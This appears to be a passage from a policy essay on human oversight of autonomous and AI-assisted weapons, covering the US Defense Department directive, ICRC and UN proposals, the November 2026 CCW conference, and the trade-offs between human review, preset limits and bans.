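The Department of Defense also requires people who use these weapons to act with "appropriate care", and the armed services to certify that operators have had suitable training. A crew that approves everything may well breach this duty of care. But the breach would be hard to prove, because the directive doesn't say how long a review should take or how many errors a crew should catch. If an operator agrees with every target the computer proposes, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, and so needs no senior review, because the operator formally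 selects the targets.

Autonomous weapons generally need a review. The reviewing officials must verify that tests covered "possible adversary actions" and took account of the harm that unauthorised interference could do. If the countermeasures expected from the enemy change substantially, the weapon may need a new review. This rule is sensible because a new countermeasure can make earlier tests worthless, but it depends on somebody learning about the countermeasure.

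Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from senior review, though not from testing. The exemption is understandable because armies have used such weapons for decades and need them urgently, but the crews operating them also have the least time to judge.

The Pentagon's rewrite of the directive is still overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the rewrite, also requires a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could help the Pentagon respond to new kinds of attack, but they could also let it loosen the rules every year.

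The order requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". A system whose crew never intervenes could still meet that definition, because the crew is able to intervene. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if its revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. Outsiders may struggle to find out, since DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

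The directive also doesn't cover targeting software such as Maven. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House version of the annual defence bill would require guidelines for AI that supports or recommends attacks. Guidelines would be useful if they specified what a reviewer must see before approving a target. The procedure behind the Minab strike might already comply with guidelines that required only a person's approval.

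### The Red Cross position and the UN draft

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked governments for a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict, as well as those that target people. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting what they target, and where and for how long they operate, and by requiring effective human supervision.

The ICRC's legal argument rests on the law of war, which places duties on people, not machines. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians and judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. This is hard when the commander doesn't know exactly what will be attacked, when or where. The ICRC also makes a moral argument. In August 2026 its president and the UN secretary-general warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans,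 according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The ICRC and many campaigners want to preserve what they call "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase from 2013, but governments have never agreed on what it means. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the UN expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. The new phrase allows human control to differ between a missile 90 seconds away and a parked lorry, but it also leaves each army free to decide what its context requires.

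The group's May 2025 draft also addresses automation bias among operators, but sets no standard for how well they must resist it. An army could therefore claim to comply after an hour of classroom instruction, even if its crews kept approving everything. A stronger text would require each army to plant errors in exercises and show that its crews catch them.

The ICRC's position and the UN draft also share a larger gap, because they cover only weapons that attack without human intervention. This leaves out any weapon that waits for a person's approval, even if that person approves every attack within two seconds. A manufacturer could avoid most of the new restrictions by adding an "approve" button.

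The general law of war would still apply, and it requires attackers to do what is feasible to check their targets. A crew that never checks probably breaks that rule, whatever kind of weapon it uses. But "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and an army that gives each reviewer 1,000 targets a day can argue that no more checking was feasible. A treaty could close the gap by counting approval as human intervention only if the person had the time and evidence to judge the target.

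### What the November 2026 conference decided

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The member states held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that, early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared.

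The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. Governments will decide whether it is binding only after that, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference therefore imposed no new duties on crews.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Russia's argument has some merit, because the law already forbids attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever tool an army uses. But existing law doesn't specify how much time or evidence a supervisor needs, and most governments at the conference thought it was written without automated targeting in mind.

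Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Løvold, who openly favours binding rules, calls it a non-committal process that either power can veto. Løvold seems closer to the truth, because the majority gave up most of what it wanted and got two more years of talks, although the option of a binding protocol remains.

### Keep people deciding

Advocates of better supervision, such as Hawley, argue that armies have given supervisors poor training and information, and could give them better. They do not claim that people are good at watching machines, but a person can notice things that nobody programmed the software to look for, and can answer for the decision afterwards.

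An enemy can attack every improvement, but even supervisors who usually miss a trick can be valuable if they warn one another. Suppose a trick always fools the software, and each crew has a one in five chance of spotting it. If ten crews face it independently, the chance that at least one spots it and can alert the others is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Without crews, ten identical computers would all fail, perhaps without anyone knowing until afterwards.

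The advantage shrinks if all ten crews see the same false picture, or if the enemy also cuts the network. It disappears if commanders ignore the one crew that objects, much as calls to cease fire were ignored on the USS Gettysburg.

### Does careful review survive competition over speed?

Careful review conflicts with a strong demand for speed. In its order, the White House tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

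The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. One of the first tasks set by the memo is to direct the services on career fields for robotics. That could help supervision if it keeps operators in the job long enough to become experts. But the command's mission is to build unmanned forces rapidly and win "the cost exchange", and neither goal gives it much reason to wait for tests of human review.

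Companies can do little to slow this down. The Pentagon wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms prohibiting the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

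Speed matters more in some fights than in others. If two artillery units detect each other at the same moment and both need 30 seconds to fire, the one that adds a 20-second check will fire second. In a strike on a known headquarters, the same 20 seconds would rarely matter. Competition is therefore likely to erode careful review first in close fights, and militaries have less justification for cutting it in planned strikes.

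Speed is also less valuable against an enemy who uses decoys. Suppose two forces have 100 missiles each. The faster force fires all of them and wastes 40 on decoys, so 60 go to real targets. The slower force checks more carefully, fires 70 and wastes seven, so 63 go to real targets and it has 30 missiles left. These figures are invented, but the side that fired quickly at decoys in the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe fared roughly like the faster force.

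This argument is the best reply supporters of supervision have to the demand for speed, because it appeals to a commander's own interest. It is less persuasive to an army that expects a short war and has plenty of ammunition. Review is also at a political disadvantage because a commander sees the delay it causes every day but may never learn about the mistakes it prevented.

### Set limits before launch

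Supporters of more autonomy argue that a person in the loop can be slow, easy to deceive and dependent on a link that an enemy can jam. They want people to decide earlier, when there is time to consult maps, intelligence officers and a lawyer. A commander would set which types of target the weapon may attack, where and during which hours, and the weapon would stay within those limits even if jamming cut off all contact.

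Software is also easier to test than a crew. Engineers might run a program through 3,000 simulated cases overnight, whereas a crew that faced one planted error per daily shift would need more than eight years to face as many. But an enemy will look for cases the engineers did not simulate.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has pointed out that a robot can hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, because it has no life to protect. The Tornado shootdown gives this argument some support, because the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. An unmanned battery could have waited for better evidence, since waiting would have put a radar at risk instead of its crew. But whoever sets the limits would have to accept the possible loss of a radar in advance, and Patriot radars are expensive and scarce.

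### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and RAND Australia, want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They object that control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who manages every detail. As machines become more capable, they argue, people should direct them as commanders direct subordinates.

Their model is mission command, a philosophy with roots in the Prussian army. The commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and defines the desired outcome. Subordinates decide how to achieve it. Australian doctrine defines control more narrowly than command, as authority over part of what subordinates do to carry out orders. A commander can therefore give up close control and remain responsible for the result.

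Commanders have never approved every shot a platoon fires, so requiring them to approve every shot a machine fires may seem inconsistent. If jamming cut the communications link, a weapon that could assess whether an attack still served its commander's purpose could in principle call off one that didn't, which a weapon with only a list of coordinates could not do.

The comparison with soldiers has important weaknesses. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Mission command depends on trust, and trust depends on competence at the assigned task. An enemy who feeds a machine false data can change the task so that the machine's past record no longer applies. A platoon has many people who can each notice an error, refuse an unlawful order and face trial for obeying one. Copies of the same program are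 likely to make the same errors, and a court cannot punish any of them.

Command can also become a formality. A commander who signs a vague statement of purpose for 500 drones every morning is as much a rubber stamp as an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target. To prevent this, meaningful human command needs its own test. For example, the commander might have to predict what the weapon would do in ten difficult cases, some involving deception, and get most right before launching it.

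### Does removing the person remove the weakness?

Removing the supervisor deprives an enemy of some methods and makes others more effective.

| Enemy's method | A person approves each attack | The weapon acts alone within preset limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sends more targets than a crew can judge | Reviews fall behind | No reviews to delay, but the weapon may run out of ammunition |
| Uses decoys or false signals | A person with other evidence may notice | The software and the limits are the only protection |
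| Provokes false alarms | The crew may stop believing real ones | The weapon may waste shots, or its commander may switch it off |
| Jams the link | The weapon gets no approval | The attack continues and nobody can recall the weapon |
| Corrupts the software | A person may notice odd results | Every copy may repeat the same mistake |

Autonomy is clearly better against overload and jamming if the main danger is that the weapon won't fire, but worse against deception if the main danger is that it will fire at the wrong thing. Autonomy moves most of the weakness to deception into the software, its data and the choice of limits. The people who made those choices can also be deceived, for example by false intelligence about which roads civilians use.

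A nominal supervisor, who has no independent evidence, adds almost no protection against deception, as the Tornado case suggests. Supporters of autonomy can cite this as a reason to remove the supervisor, but it is at least as good a reason to give the supervisor evidence. Autonomy makes more sense where evidence cannot arrive in time and the limits on the weapon leave few wrong things to hit, as with a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles far out at sea.

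### Prohibit the worst arrangements

Sharkey would prohibit arrangements in which people are unlikely to deliberate: those where a person merely approves a target that a program has selected, those that give a person only a short time to veto an attack, and full autonomy.

A person with good evidence can make a real judgment when approving a machine's choice. The objection to simple approval is that people under pressure tend to confirm the machine's answer, but labels did not measurably sway the Australian trainees, who could see the target for themselves. A complete ban would stop even an officer with an hour to decide and fresh images from approving a target that software had found.

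A ban on approving machine-selected targets would also be easy to evade. Sharkey would let a person choose from a list of targets if they really deliberated, so a manufacturer could add two implausible targets to the one its software prefers. The officer would then choose from three with no more thought than before, and an inspector would find it much harder to measure deliberation than to count the targets on the list.

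The case against short veto windows is stronger. The law of war requires attackers to presume that someone is a civilian when in doubt. A veto system reverses this in practice, because the attack goes ahead if the operator can't resolve the doubt in time. An enemy can cause this by overloading the crew, however well trained it is.

With full autonomy, nobody considers the particular target. Opponents add that this can leave nobody clearly responsible for a mistake. Defenders answer that the commander who launched the weapon is responsible. Holding the commander responsible works well if the commander could foresee that kind of mistake, but less well if an enemy caused the mistake by a method nobody knew about.

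Banning a particular arrangement also has a practical advantage, because officers, lawyers and allies can object to a definite breach. A general duty to supervise well can erode gradually, as an hour of review becomes ten minutes and then 20 seconds, without anyone having to announce that human judgement has ended.

### Missile defence under a ban

The hardest case for a ban on veto-only control is a mass missile attack. If 30 ballistic missiles approach and the battery has 90 seconds to fire, a reviewer who needs 20 seconds per missile can judge only four, so the battery would need at least eight reviewers. Two reviewers could judge all 30 if they spent five seconds on each, but they would be doing little more than pressing a button.

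An officer could instead approve firing at the whole salvo at once, making everything that falls steeply into a closed zone in the next two minutes a permitted target. This is in substance a preset limit that a person actively decides to switch on, and it leaves the city with a workable defence. But the officer has judged only that an attack is under way and hasn't judged each track. If the enemy can make a friendly jet look like one of the missiles, the approval covers the jet too.

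Supporters of prohibition can accept that. Sharkey has elsewhere treated automatic defences that react to incoming shells and missiles in uncluttered surroundings, under constant human monitoring, as a separate category. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not by itself stop a battery from shooting at missiles. A ban could therefore cover a good deal without leaving a city undefended, as long as the exception for defensive weapons also depends on how empty the airspace is. Constant monitoring would be a weak safeguard because vigilance fades quickly.

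A government would still find it hard to check that its rivals were obeying a ban. A foreign inspector could not tell from looking at a Patriot launcher, for example, which mode its crew would use in a war. An army that kept the ban could then face one that had secretly prepared to break it. This problem matters most in close fights, where seconds count. It matters much less for bans on weapons that search for and attack people in cities, because their use leaves victims and wreckage for investigators to examine.

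### A treaty without the largest militaries

Løvold argues that governments serious about protecting people will now have to pursue binding rules outside the CCW. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s, when they left the CCW's consensus process and wrote their own treaty, which most countries have joined. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that a similar group might exist, although according to JURIST the count includes states that are merely open to negotiating such an instrument.

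The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and would probably stay out of a strong treaty on autonomous weapons too. Five of Russia's neighbours (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) have left the landmine treaty since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Countries that expect to be attacked are reluctant to give up a weapon that their likely enemy keeps. They also have a reason to keep autonomous drones, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator.

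A treaty could still influence countries outside it, because allies that fight together need compatible rules and manufacturers want to sell to as many armies as possible. The landmine treaty made mines an embarrassment for many armies that had treated them as ordinary equipment. A narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have the best chance of a similar effect, because governments could accept it without giving up their missile defences. It would not protect a friendly pilot returning to base, whose safety would still depend on the missile battery's limits and its crew.
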